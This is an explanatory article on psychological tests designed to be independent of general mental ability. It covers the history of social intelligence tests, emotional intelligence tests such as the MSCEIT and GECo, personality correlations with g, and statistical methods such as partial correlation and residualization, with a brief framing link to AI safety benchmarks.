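# Psychological tests designed to be independent of general ability: their validity record and its lessons for AI safety benchmarks

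## What it means for a test to be independent of ability

General mental ability, or *g*, is the common factor that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Scores on ability tests predict school grades and job performance, but for about a century psychologists have also tried to measure qualities that these scores should not capture, such as social skill, emotional intelligence, honesty and personality. Many of these tests unintentionally measure *g* as well. If abler people find it easier to score well on a test of honesty, the test partly measures intelligence, and an employer who uses it alongside an ability test counts intelligence twice. Developers of AI safety benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing how safely AI models behave, face a similar problem, because models that do well on one capability benchmark also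 tend to do well on others.

### g, loadings and two kinds of test

When psychologists give a varied set of mental tests to a large group of people, nearly all the correlations between the tests are positive, a pattern called the positive manifold. (A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) Average correlations near 1 would have meant that the tests all measured a single ability, and averages near 0 that they measured unrelated abilities. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) recounts that the averages were about .30 to .50, which was compatible with both Charles Spearman's single general intelligence (*g*) and L. L. Thurstone's set of distinct abilities. Many researchers now accept a compromise, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which is a hierarchy with *g* at the top,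 10 to 15 broad abilities such as verbal and visuospatial reasoning below it, and specific tasks at the bottom.

Factor analysis, the statistical method behind such models, gives each test a loading on *g*, which measures how strongly the test is related to that factor. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in test scores associated with *g*. If a vocabulary test loads .80 on *g*, a mechanical puzzle loads .50, and the two have nothing else in common, their correlation will be .80 × .50 = .40. The factor summarizes correlations like this one, and its exact value depends on which tests the researcher includes. Factor analysis does not establish what causes the correlations.

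Spearman and Thurstone were arguing about ability tests, which have better and worse answers and record the best a person can do. A self-report questionnaire asks people how they usually feel or behave, and there is no correct answer to "I enjoy meeting new people". The choice of format has a large effect on the correlation with *g*, but using a questionnaire does not guarantee a low one. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, an ability test, people look at photographs of the area around the eyes and pick the word that best describes what the face conveys. It correlated .27 with *g* in *Measuring Individual Differences in Measures of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, while the empathy quotient, a questionnaire meant to measure much the same thing, correlated −.15. But the systematizing quotient, a questionnaire about people's interest in rules and systems, also correlated .27 in that study.

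Self-reports and skill-based tests also may not measure the same thing. Heck, a researcher at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reported an exploratory study and a preregistered replication with 927 participants in total. People who claimed better social skills than average did worse on three skill-based tests of social intelligence than people who made no such claim, by about half a standard deviation (.46 and .58). Claims about one's own general intelligence showed no such reversal.

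### What psychologists mean by validity

A construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure. Two kinds of evidence help show whether the test measures it. Convergent validity is evidence that measures of the same construct agree. For example, two tests of social skill should rank people in roughly the same order. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure is distinct from measures of other constructs. A test of social skill, for instance, should correlate less with a vocabulary test than with other tests of social skill.

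Discriminant evidence is worth little without convergent evidence, because a bad enough test will correlate weakly with everything, including vocabulary. Reliability, the share of the differences in scores that is not random error, limits how strongly a test can correlate with anything else. A test with a reliability of .10 cannot be expected to correlate above about .32, the square root of .10. Bryan and Mayer found that the reliabilities of social intelligence tests ranged from .10 to .98 and averaged .63, so they corrected their correlations for unreliability before comparing them.

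Two tests can also seem to measure different things only because their formats differ. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, point out that the few early studies to separate social from academic intelligence had mostly measured social intelligence with questionnaires and academic intelligence with right-or-wrong tests. A low correlation between the two might then reflect a difference between the constructs or only a difference between the formats. The usual remedy is a multitrait-multimethod design, in which researchers measure each construct in several formats and check whether scores for the same construct in different formats correlate more strongly than scores for different constructs in the same format.

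Criterion validity is the relation between a score and an outcome outside the test, such as job performance. For social intelligence, the evidence is thin and contradictory. According to Kang and colleagues, a 1983 study by Ford and Tisak found that measures of social intelligence explained 18% of the variance in judges' ratings of people's social behavior in an interview, while academic tests explained 13%. An earlier study by Keating found no such advantage, but it used a personality inventory as its outcome. Incremental validity is how much a score improves the prediction of an outcome when another score, here ability, is already used. Ford and Tisak's percentages do not show incremental validity, because two predictors that explain 18% and 13% separately may explain much of the same variance.

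### Three claims about independence

"Independent of ability" can stand for three different claims, and writers often offer evidence for one of them as if it settled another.

The strictest claim is that a test's score has zero correlation with ability. This is the easiest claim to check, but a zero correlation alone is very little evidence that a test is good, since the result of a coin toss also has zero correlation with ability. It may even count against a test of something called an intelligence, because some researchers hold that an intelligence should correlate at least modestly with other intelligences. Kang and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Lee and co-workers that estimated the correlation between social and academic intelligence at .37. A model that fixed the correlation at zero fitted the data about as well, so Kang and colleagues ask whether the social measures had captured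 an intelligence at all.

A more modest claim is that the construct is distinct from ability. Distinct things can correlate strongly, as height and weight do. Bryan and Mayer pooled 2,322 correlations from 87 studies and compared tests of reasoning about people (social, emotional and personal intelligence, the last being the ability to understand personality) with tests of reasoning about things, such as numbers, shapes and abstract patterns. After correction for unreliability, the people tests correlated .43 with one another and .29 with the thing tests. This gap supports a distinction, though the two kinds of test are still correlated. The studies that Kang and colleagues consider the strongest also support a distinction. None of the three models that assigned every social and academic measure to a single factor fitted the data, although the correlations between particular social and academic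 constructs ran as high as .79.

Employers and admissions offices usually care whether a test score helps predict an outcome beyond what ability already predicts. A test can measure something entirely distinct from ability and still not improve the prediction. Whether it does also depends on the outcome, so the same test might add nothing when predicting an engineer's performance but a fair amount when predicting a counselor's.

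### Controlling for ability

The partial correlation is the standard way to put a number on this. For a test *x*, an outcome *y* and general mental ability *g*, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot g}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^{2})(1-r_{yg}^{2})}}$$

Suppose an emotional intelligence test correlates .30 with *g* and .20 with job performance, and *g* correlates .50 with performance. If *g* were the only link between the test and performance, they would still correlate .30 × .50 = .15. The numerator of the partial correlation subtracts this .15 from the observed .20, leaving .05. The denominator, √(.91 × .75) ≈ .83, rescales the result to the variance that remains in the test and in performance after *g* is removed from both. The partial correlation is therefore .05 / .83, or about .06.

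So *g* alone would have produced three quarters of the raw correlation. *g* by itself explains 25% of the variance in performance, and adding the emotional intelligence test raises that to about 25.3%, an incremental validity of about 0.3 percentage points. The raw .20 is still accurate, and an employer who used no ability test would get the full benefit of it, but one who already tests ability would gain almost nothing by buying the emotional intelligence test.

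The formula also shows that one of the three claims can be true without the others. If a test's correlation with *g* is zero, the subtracted term vanishes and none of the test's predictive power comes from *g*, though the test may predict nothing. A test that correlates .30 with *g* and .35 with performance has a partial correlation with performance of about .24, which makes it far more useful than a coin toss, even though it is less independent of *g* in the strict sense.

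Bryan and Mayer warn that an apparent gain in validity can be an artifact, because a new test may only add reliable measurement of what the old one measured imperfectly. This matters for nearly every claim of incremental validity. As a hypothetical example, suppose two ability tests measure only *g*, each with a reliability of .80 and a correlation of .50 with performance. They will correlate .80 with each other. When one is controlled for, the other still has a partial correlation with performance of (.50 − .40) / √(.36 × .75), or about .19. That is three times the figure for the emotional intelligence test, even though the second ability test measures nothing new.

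The same error makes the emotional intelligence test look better than it is, because controlling for ability with one short test controls for only part of it. If the .30 and the .50 in the example came from an ability test with a reliability of .80, correcting for that test's error would lower the partial correlation from .06 to below .02.

### Social intelligence, the first attempt

The first serious attempt to measure something other than ordinary intelligence began with a magazine article, *Intelligence and Its Uses* (Thorndike, 1920). It divided intelligence into abstract intelligence for ideas and symbols, mechanical intelligence for things, and social intelligence, "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls". The best mechanic in a factory, Thorndike wrote, may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence. Edward Thorndike, a psychologist at Columbia University,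 did not oppose testing, but he doubted that anyone could test social intelligence because it "eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory". He imagined showing a child photographs of faces and asking which lady was worried, but questioned whether pictures could safely stand in for real people.

Psychologists at George Washington University built a test of social intelligence. The Harvard Crimson (1925) reported that Professor Fred Moss had given it to the university's 1,200 students to find out which of them were good mixers and would get along in the world. Two years later, Scientific American's *Are You Socially Intelligent?* analyzed the scores of 7,000 people. In one part of a later, shortened form of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, people picked out faces they had studied earlier. The other parts were mostly reading. People chose solutions to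 social problems, marked statements about human behavior true or false, named the mental state behind a remark, and selected the best ending for a joke.

The test's scores accordingly correlated with verbal intelligence, at up to .70 (about half the variance), as Weis and Süß (2005) report in *Social Intelligence*. They report no evidence that the test agreed with other measures of social intelligence. Edward Thorndike's son Robert and Stein reviewed the evidence in 1937 and concluded that the test measured mainly the ability to understand and work with words. Kang and colleagues list this review among a series of early studies in which tests of social intelligence correlated highly with academic tests and poorly with one another.

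Weis and Süß's explanation, which fits Edward Thorndike's doubts fairly well, is that novel material and highly structured tasks make a social test resemble an academic one. Written questions about social life have both features. People in a real conversation read faces, voices and timing all at once, whereas a written question gives them a paragraph to read word by word and reason about.

Researchers had nearly abandoned the construct of social intelligence less than two decades after it was first proposed, according to *Quantifying social performance*, a 2023 review. *Quants and poets* reports that David Wechsler, who created the best-known intelligence scales, saw social intelligence as just general intelligence applied to social situations, and his view prevailed. Landy notes in *History, Her Story* that psychologists were still giving the test in the early 1960s, and calls most of the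 research around it a "largely mindless empirical search" for correlates.

Wechsler's verdict was probably too strong. In Bryan and Mayer's pooled data, social intelligence tests correlate .38 with comprehension knowledge, which includes vocabulary, and .30 with fluid intelligence, the ability to see abstract relationships. Tests that mainly measured vocabulary would correlate more strongly with comprehension knowledge. The correlation with reading and writing ability was .78, but it comes from a single sample of 646 people. The more persistent weakness is that social intelligence tests do not consistently measure the same thing, since they correlate only .33 with one another and .23 with tests of emotional intelligence.

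The face recognition part of the George Washington test may have been judged too harshly. The paper *Face recognition* argues that psychologists had early evidence that recognizing faces was a specific skill but misread it as a sign of invalid measurement. When a test correlates weakly with everything else, its scores may be noise or it may measure a real and separate ability. Researchers have to check the test's reliability to tell which.

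Using pictures instead of words also failed to settle whether a test was independent of ability. In the 1960s, J. P. Guilford's group at the University of Southern California replaced most of the words in its tests with photographs and cartoons. Maureen O'Sullivan, who built the tests with Richard de Mille, recalls in her reply to Landy that a battery of 47 tests yielded the five factors they had predicted. But Weis and Süß recount that when Riggio and colleagues gave four of the published tests alongside a vocabulary scale in 1991, the picture tests loaded on the same factor as vocabulary. Their correlations with a questionnaire on social skills were near zero.

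### Three routes to independence

One of the three main ways to keep ability out of a score is to change how people respond, for instance by asking them to describe themselves instead of asking questions with right answers. This often lowers the correlation with *g*, as it did for the empathy quotient. But the score then depends on how well people know themselves and how honestly they answer, and job applicants have reasons to make themselves look better than they are.

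Test makers can instead keep the format and drop the questions that load most on the unwanted factor. They do something similar for fairness when they drop items on which groups differ even after being matched on the trait. Dropping items risks construct drift, a change in what the scale measures. For example, removing every wordy question from the George Washington test would have left little besides the faces.

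They can instead leave the test unchanged and remove ability statistically. This method, called residualization, predicts each person's score from ability and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. In the sample used, that difference has zero correlation with the ability measure by construction, so it automatically meets the strictest claim of independence. But all of the measurement error remains. If a social intelligence test has the average reliability of .63 and correlates .70 with verbal ability, subtracting the verbal part leaves about half the variance, and nearly three quarters of that half is random error.

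## Emotional intelligence tests with right and wrong answers

Research on how well people understand one another revived after 1990, when the psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer described reasoning about emotions as an ability and called it emotional intelligence. Other researchers use the same name for a mix of traits such as optimism and motivation, which they measure with questionnaires. Salovey and Mayer later worked with David Caruso to build the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), the best-known ability test in the field. They had to avoid the problem with the George Washington test, whose scores had largely reflected skill with words.

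### The MSCEIT and its answer key

The test's 141 questions cover four abilities, which Mayer and Salovey call branches. For perceiving emotions, people rate how much happiness, fear or another emotion a face or an abstract picture conveys, from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). For using emotions, they judge which moods would help with a particular kind of thinking, and they compare feelings with sensations such as color and temperature. For understanding emotions, they work out which simpler emotions make up a complex one and how a feeling is likely to change. For managing emotions, they rate strategies for handling their own feelings or someone else's.

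The MSCEIT's developers offered two scoring keys. Consensus scoring credits each answer with the share of a large general sample that gave it, so an answer that 75% of the sample gave is worth .75. Expert scoring applies the same rule to a panel of emotion researchers. In practice the two keys hardly differ. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, gave the test to 729 people in French-speaking Belgium and found that scores from the two keys correlated .94 to .99 across the parts of the test. The keys had correlated only .26 on the MSCEIT's predecessor, and Fiori and colleagues suspect that the developers achieved the higher agreement by making the questions somewhat worse.

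Scoring by majority opinion penalizes unusual skill. Most people cannot tell a fake smile from a real one, so the few who can would lose points for answering correctly. Ordinary intelligence tests use questions that most people get wrong to identify the most able people.

Fiori and colleagues used item response theory to examine how well the MSCEIT separates people at different levels. Its models estimate the chance of each answer from the person's level on a trait and the difficulty of the question. A single reliability figure, such as the .93 in the MSCEIT's manual, cannot show whether a test is more precise for some people than for others. All four branches gave the most information about people more than one standard deviation below the mean. People at average and high levels tended to give the same answers. On 43 of the 50 perception questions, the most common answer was 1, so people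 often earned the highest credit for reporting that an emotion was absent. Fiori and colleagues conclude that the test suits clinical groups likely to score low, but that employers should not rely on it to tell average applicants from very good ones.

This imprecision also makes it harder to judge whether the test is independent of ability. If the test barely separates people in the upper half of the range, their scores will correlate weakly with everything, including *g*. Of the 87 studies that Bryan and Mayer pooled, 58 used university students, who probably also vary less in ability than the general population. Bryan and Mayer corrected for unreliability, but that does not undo the effect of a narrow range, so their estimates of the overlap with ability may be somewhat low.

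### How much the scores overlap with ability

In those pooled data, ability tests of emotional intelligence correlated .29 with fluid intelligence, .35 with comprehension knowledge (often called crystallized intelligence), .24 with quantitative knowledge and .17 with visuospatial processing. They correlated .50 with one another. Tests of a distinct construct should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other abilities, and social intelligence tests had failed to do so.

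Bryan and Mayer also divided the tests behind the .50 into general tests of emotional intelligence and tests that only measure how well people recognize emotions in faces, voices or posture. The general tests correlated .52 with one another and the recognition tests .57, but the correlation between the two kinds was only .33, about as low as the correlation between emotional intelligence and comprehension knowledge. People who are good at reading faces may therefore be only slightly more likely than others to be good at reasoning about feelings.

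The overlap with ability also depends on the branch. Bryan and Mayer cite an earlier meta-analysis in which the branches correlated .21 to .50 with fluid intelligence and .18 to .39 with crystallized intelligence. For total scores, the correlations were .33 and .26. Völker (2020), in *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence*, notes that tests of understanding emotions have shown the strongest associations with crystallized intelligence. This is unsurprising, because a person asked which emotions combine to make "contempt" needs to know exactly what the word means.

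### A place under *g*

*Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) compared whole models of how abilities are related to test whether emotional intelligence is a separate ability or general ability applied to feelings. Correlations between pairs of tests cannot show this. The researchers collected scores from 688 college and community college students. Fifteen measures covered ordinary abilities, three each for fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence, quantitative reasoning, visual processing and retrieval from memory. Six more came from the MSCEIT, two each for perceiving, understanding and managing emotions.

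MacCann and colleagues fitted four kinds of model to these scores:

- In a one-factor model, every measure loads on *g* and on nothing else. This model should fit if emotional intelligence is only general ability applied to feelings.
- In an oblique model, each ability has its own factor, and the factors can correlate freely. The model offers no explanation of why they correlate.
- In a hierarchical model, *g* sits above the separate factors and accounts for the correlations between them.
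- In a bifactor model, each measure loads directly on *g* and also on a factor for its own ability, which is uncorrelated with *g*.

Two models fitted adequately. One was an oblique model with eight factors, five for the ordinary abilities and three for the emotional ones. The other was a hierarchical model in which perceiving, understanding and managing emotions formed a single emotional intelligence factor, which loaded .80 on *g*. MacCann and colleagues took the second result as evidence that emotional intelligence is part of the structure of intelligence, because the emotional tasks form their own group and that group is related to *g* as established broad abilities are. They proposed adding it to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model at the same level as fluid intelligence and visual processing.

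The result supports the claim that emotional intelligence is a distinct construct, though it rules out a zero correlation with general ability. The factor shares 64% of its variance with *g*, but other broad abilities also load highly on *g*. If that overlap meant emotional intelligence was mostly general ability, the same would be true of fluid intelligence. A more serious worry is that all the emotional tasks came from one test, so they might form a group because they share a question style and scoring method.

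Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, repeated the comparison without the MSCEIT. Their 830 participants took a ten-item version of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, two tests built on short emotional scenarios, and brief tests of fluid and crystallized intelligence. One measure of fit was the comparative fit index, which is closer to 1 when a model fits the data better and should be at least .90. The one-factor model reached only .813, while the oblique model and the hierarchical model with a separate emotional intelligence factor both reached .939. The bifactor models produced no solution. In the hierarchical model, emotional intelligence loaded .70 on *g*, close to the .74 for fluid intelligence.

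The replication is better evidence that emotional intelligence is distinct than that the size of its loading is right. The study covered only two ordinary abilities, so it had little to define *g* with. To get possible values from the hierarchical model, Evans and colleagues had to set the variance unique to crystallized intelligence to zero, which made crystallized intelligence and *g* identical in that model. The .70 loading is therefore in effect an error-corrected correlation between emotional intelligence and a single 16-item test of verbal reasoning.

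Loadings of .70 and .80 are compatible with the pooled correlations of .29 and .35 because the emotional intelligence factor contains only what its branches have in common, while a score on one test also reflects skills peculiar to that test and random error. The results of Evans and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. The three emotional branches loaded .88 on average on the emotional intelligence factor, so the model implies a correlation of .88 × .70 × .74 = .46 between a typical branch and fluid intelligence if the tests had no error. With the tests' actual reliabilities, the implied correlation is about .34, close to the observed average of .32.

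The factor's loading is the relevant number for a theorist who wants to know where emotional intelligence belongs among human abilities. But employers and universities buy scores, which overlap with ability much less than the factor does, partly just because the scores contain more error.

### What remains after subtracting ability

A residualized score is less reliable than the original, and a short formula gives the loss. Suppose a test's scores have a variance of 1 and a reliability of $r_{xx}$. If the test correlates $r$ with ability, ability accounts for $r^{2}$ of the variance, and all of this comes out of the reliable share, because random error is unrelated to ability. What remains is a total variance of $1-r^{2}$, of which $r_{xx}-r^{2}$ is reliable. The reliability of the residual is therefore

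$$r_{\text{residual}}=\frac{r_{xx}-r^{2}}{1-r^{2}}$$

assuming an ability measure free of error. A test with a reliability of .80 keeps .78 if it correlates .30 with ability, but only .61 if it correlates .70.

| Reliability of the test | Residual, *r* = .30 | Residual, *r* = .50 | Residual, *r* = .70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .90 | .89 | .87 | .80 |
| .80 | .78 | .73 | .61 |
| .60 | .56 | .47 | .22 |

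When a test correlates strongly with ability, the scores left after removing ability (the residual) stay fairly reliable only if the test itself is very reliable. The emotional intelligence tests in Bryan and Mayer's data had an average reliability of .74. If the error-free part of such a test correlates .35 with ability, as their figure for comprehension knowledge suggests, the residual has a reliability of about .71. If it correlates .80, like the factor in MacCann and colleagues' model, the residual's reliability falls to about .51, meaning that nearly half of the variance in residual scores is noise.

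*How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* (Simonet, Miller and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem with a different test, the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo). In its emotion recognition part, people watch short videos of actors speaking an invented language and choose the emotion. The other parts describe situations at work. One question about understanding emotions asks what someone is most likely to feel before giving a presentation in a foreign language they struggle with. The GECo separates emotion regulation, which is about people's own negative feelings, from emotion management, which is about other people's.

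Simonet and colleagues used a variant of the bifactor model in which fluid intelligence defines the general factor, so each emotional factor contains only what fluid intelligence does not predict. They found that these residual emotional abilities still predicted outcomes related to adjustment and motivation. When they also controlled for the Big Five personality traits, emotion recognition and emotion regulation still helped predict grade point average and students' emotional engagement, though in opposite directions.

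However, only emotion regulation had enough reliable variance beyond the general factor for researchers to use its score by itself. This is consistent with the result for emotion recognition, because researchers can model how a factor relates to grades across a whole sample while separating out random error. If a university computed a residual recognition score for one applicant, that score would include the error.

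The formula suggests that regulation was the exception because there was little general ability to subtract from it. Simonet and colleagues found that it was independent of general ability, so the residual was nearly as reliable as the original score. Völker had found something similar when she gave the GECo and a set of cognitive tests to 188 students, most of them women. Emotion regulation was the least related to the other abilities, and its one notable correlation with a cognitive test, verbal fluency, was negative.

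But the way the GECo measures regulation may explain why regulation scores are independent of ability. People read about an upsetting situation and choose the reaction they would most likely have. They score well if they consistently choose strategies that psychologists consider adaptive, such as looking at the situation differently, over others such as rumination. This is close to asking people how they usually behave, even though the answers have a scoring key. The management questions also ask about people's likely behavior, but their scores did correlate with some of Völker's cognitive tests. In the management questions, the best strategy depends on the situation, so people have to work out which one fits. If this explanation is right, the one part of the GECo that is clearly independent of ability is the part least like an ability test.

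Another drawback of using fluid intelligence to represent general ability is that some of what the residual scores add to the prediction of grades could be vocabulary. In Völker's sample, emotion recognition, understanding and management were related primarily to the crystallized tests, which covered general knowledge, verbal fluency and word meaning. Subtracting fluid intelligence removes only the part of this knowledge that correlates with fluid reasoning.

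### The MSCEIT 2

In 1990 Salovey and Mayer conceded that the skills they were describing might not form a coherent construct. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, present emotional intelligence as a broad intelligence within the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. Because they class it as an intelligence, they expect it to correlate at around .60 with other broad intelligences once a factor model has removed measurement error. Critics of the early social intelligence tests, by contrast, counted a strong correlation with ability as a failure.

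A theory that allows both overlap and distinctness needs limits, or no result could count against it. Mayer and colleagues say the abilities within emotional intelligence should correlate above .60 but below .95 with one another. Among 3,000 adults in the United States and Canada, three of the four abilities met this standard, with correlations of .77 to .91. The fourth, perceiving emotions, correlated only .52 to .57 with the others. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that perceiving emotions could be a separate broad intelligence, which would fit Bryan and Mayer's results for recognition tests, but they keep it in the test until there is more evidence.

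They also replaced the scoring. Eight psychologists who had published research on emotions received manuals summarizing the literature on each branch. They decided whether each answer deserved full, partial or no credit, discussed their disagreements, and removed questions that had no clear answer. Mayer and colleagues call this veridical scoring. In principle it deals with the fake smile problem, because an answer can be correct even if most people get it wrong. The new version also drops most of the 1-to-5 ratings. Some people habitually choose the high or low end of such a scale, and this habit had added unwanted variation to scores on the original MSCEIT.

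The finished MSCEIT 2 has 83 scored questions and an overall reliability of .88, but its "connecting emotions" branch, which replaced "using emotions", has a reliability of only .56. Like its predecessor, the test is more precise for low scorers. The 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way for someone who scores 85 and nearly 15 points for someone who scores 130. People's estimates of their own emotional skills were essentially unrelated to their scores (a correlation of −.07).

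Mayer and colleagues do not report correlations between the MSCEIT 2 and tests of ordinary ability, so its overlap with *g* is unknown, but it may be higher than the old test's. In a comparison with 221 people, the new total score correlated .69 with the old total, .91 with the old understanding branch, and between .38 and .53 with the other old branches. These figures are less certain because they were corrected for unreliability and for the sample's narrow range of scores. Still, the new total seems to measure mostly what the old understanding branch measured, and that kind of test has tended to overlap most with crystallized intelligence. Researchers could settle the matter by giving the MSCEIT 2 and a vocabulary test to the same people.

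### Predicting grades and job performance

Mayer and colleagues write that ability tests of emotional intelligence improve predictions of academic achievement and job performance beyond those based on other broad intelligences. They cite several earlier studies, but those used older tests. The claim also comes from the MSCEIT's developers and researchers at its publisher, Multi-Health Systems. They expect the MSCEIT 2 to predict outcomes at least as well as the original because the two correlate .69 and the new test has better scoring.

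A correlation of .69 is weak support for that expectation. The two tests share a little under half of their variance, and the shared part may not be what predicted outcomes in the old test. If the old test correlated .30 with job performance, for example, the new test's correlation could mathematically be anywhere from −.48 to .90. Values near those extremes are implausible, but the range shows how little the old test's record establishes about the new one. If the MSCEIT 2 does overlap more with crystallized intelligence, it could predict grades better than the original while adding less to the prediction from an ability test.

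Fiori and colleagues point out that agreeableness, a personality trait, has predicted a substantial amount of the variance in emotional intelligence scores. In a study that controls only for ability, some of the predictive power credited to emotional intelligence may therefore be what a personality questionnaire would have provided. The GECo study is stronger here because it controlled for both fluid ability and personality. But its results are a poor argument for using a single overall score, because recognition and regulation predicted in opposite directions and adding them could cancel much of what each contributes.

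How much these tests add to prediction also depends on the outcome. Bryan and Mayer report that tests of personal intelligence predicted performance beyond verbal, quantitative and visuospatial ability in college courses about people, but not in science, technology, engineering and mathematics courses. Emotional intelligence may follow the same pattern, in which case a grade point average, which mixes both kinds of course, could hide a real gain in some of them. On present evidence, measuring particular emotional abilities probably improves the prediction of particular outcomes modestly. The evidence that a total score generally improves the prediction of grades or job performance is much weaker.

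One proposal for increasing that gain is to measure how people process emotional information rather than what they know about emotions. Fiori and colleagues cite several studies in which scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence were unrelated to this processing, which suggests that the tests mainly measure knowledge. In a review chapter, Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer therefore distinguish a crystallized component of emotional intelligence, based on knowledge, from a fluid component, based on processing. A test of the fluid component should depend less on vocabulary, but it might correlate more strongly with fluid intelligence.

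## Personality and emotional intelligence questionnaires, and what incentives do to them

Scores depend much less on general mental ability when people describe themselves than when they answer questions with right answers, even if they are describing their own ability. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which people's ratings of their own intelligence correlated only about .33 with their intelligence test scores, so the two shared about 11% of their variance.

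A questionnaire score can still correlate with ability for several reasons. The trait itself may correlate with ability, as curiosity might. The questionnaire may include items on which people rate their own skills. People who want something from the assessor, such as a job, may also work out which answers will please, and abler people may be better at this. Only this last reason depends on incentives. Most studies of personality and intelligence have used people with little to gain from their answers, so they provide a baseline for judging the effect of incentives.

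### Personality traits and *g*

Most personality questionnaires measure some version of the Big Five, which are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers often reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability. Each trait covers several narrower ones, called facets. Openness, for example, includes interest in ideas and interest in art.

Anglim and colleagues pooled 272 studies with 162,636 people, and each study used one of four common questionnaires. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) covered a much wider range of questionnaires, with up to 403,087 people for a single broad trait. The "corrected" column below gives estimates of what Stanek and Ones's correlations would be if neither the questionnaires nor the ability tests contained random error.

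| Trait | Anglim and colleagues, observed | Stanek and Ones, observed | Stanek and Ones, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .17 | .21 | .26 |
| Neuroticism | −.08 | −.07 | −.08 |
| Conscientiousness | −.02 | .01 | .01 |
| Extraversion | −.01 | −.01 | −.02 |
| Agreeableness | .00 | −.01 | −.01 |

The two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. Still, the correlations between three of the five traits and ability are about as close to zero as one could expect from real data. By comparison, ability tests of emotional intelligence had average correlations of .29 with fluid intelligence and .35 with comprehension knowledge.

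Openness is the clear exception, and most of its correlation with general intelligence comes from a few facets. In Anglim and colleagues' data from the NEO, the most common of the four questionnaires, openness to ideas correlated .25 and openness to unconventional values .16, but openness to art and to feelings correlated only .06 each. Stanek and Ones estimated the corrected correlation for interest in ideas at .40.

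Researchers disagree about why curious people score higher. According to investment theories, curiosity leads people to put more effort into learning, which builds knowledge. If so, interest in ideas should correlate more strongly with crystallized intelligence, which reflects knowledge, than with fluid intelligence. Anglim and colleagues found almost no difference (.27 and .25). Openness to art, feelings and values did correlate more strongly with crystallized intelligence. This fits better with the idea that people come to enjoy what they are good at, so that people with strong verbal knowledge develop artistic and literary interests. But these correlations come from a single point in people's lives, so they can't show whether the interest or the ability came first.

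Whether the correlation is a flaw in openness questionnaires depends on what openness is supposed to be. The psychologist Colin DeYoung treats intelligence as a component of openness, and the questionnaire he helped develop asks people to rate their own intellect. Its openness score correlated .25 with intelligence, against .16 for the NEO, which leaves such items out. Someone who wants a score free of ability can omit self-rated intellect with little loss. Also dropping the items about ideas would be a more serious change. In the HEXACO, a questionnaire with six broad traits instead of five, appreciation of art correlated only .01 with intelligence. A scale made only of such items would be almost independent of *g*, but it would measure interest in art rather than openness, which is the construct drift that removing items risks.

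Neuroticism may correlate negatively with intelligence scores because anxious people do worse under test conditions than they otherwise could. The intelligence test would then partly measure anxiety. Stanek and Ones found a corrected correlation with ability of −.20 for test anxiety and only −.07 for anxiety in general, which is compatible with this account. But people who often do badly on tests also have good reason to become anxious about them. Anglim and colleagues add that most of the evidence comes from confidential research settings, where anxiety about the test should matter least. In their high-stakes samples, the correlation between neuroticism and ability was no stronger (−.05, against −.08 in low-stakes samples), so anxiety during the test is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

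Some traits that are apparently unrelated to ability have facets that correlate weakly with it in opposite directions. Within conscientiousness, the NEO's competence facet, which includes some self-rated achievement, correlated .05 with intelligence, and its order facet correlated −.04. Within extraversion, assertiveness correlated .04 and gregariousness −.08. These correlations are tiny, but they show that a broad trait's correlation with ability can be zero partly because those of its facets cancel out. The HEXACO's honesty–humility trait correlated .02 overall, though employers who want to screen for honesty more often use dedicated integrity tests.

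### A single sample that changed the results

Stanek and Ones's full table includes much larger correlations with intelligence for some narrow traits, such as .32 for industriousness and .26 for compassion. On these figures, hard-working and compassionate people would be noticeably more intelligent than others, even though the broader traits of conscientiousness and agreeableness are unrelated to intelligence.

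Most of this comes from Project Talent, a survey of American high school students that began in 1960 and supplied about 354,500 people to these estimates. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, repeated the analysis without it:

| Trait | Corrected correlation with *g* | Without Project Talent | People remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industriousness | .32 | .13 | 29,414 |
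| Compassion | .26 | −.01 | 3,021 |
| Order | .17 | −.03 | 35,457 |
| Uneven temper | −.29 | −.08 | 42,121 |
| Openness | .26 | .26 | 280,446 |

A meta-analysis normally gives larger samples more weight, so one huge sample can determine the result. Project Talent supplied about 99% of the people behind the original estimate for compassion, so that estimate came almost entirely from one survey with one set of questions. Removing Project Talent brings the results closer to other evidence. The correlation for order, for instance, changes from positive to slightly negative, as in Anglim and colleagues' data. The estimate for openness as a broad trait is unaffected because it did not include Project Talent.

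### Ability in the answers

The answers behind a trait score can be related to ability even when the score itself is nearly independent of it. Anglim and colleagues showed this with regression, which finds the weighted combination of answers or scores that best predicts intelligence. The multiple correlation, *R*, is the correlation between predicted and actual intelligence. For the Big Five together, *R* was .23. For the 30 facets of the NEO, it was .40, and the facets explained about three times as much variance as the NEO's five broad traits.

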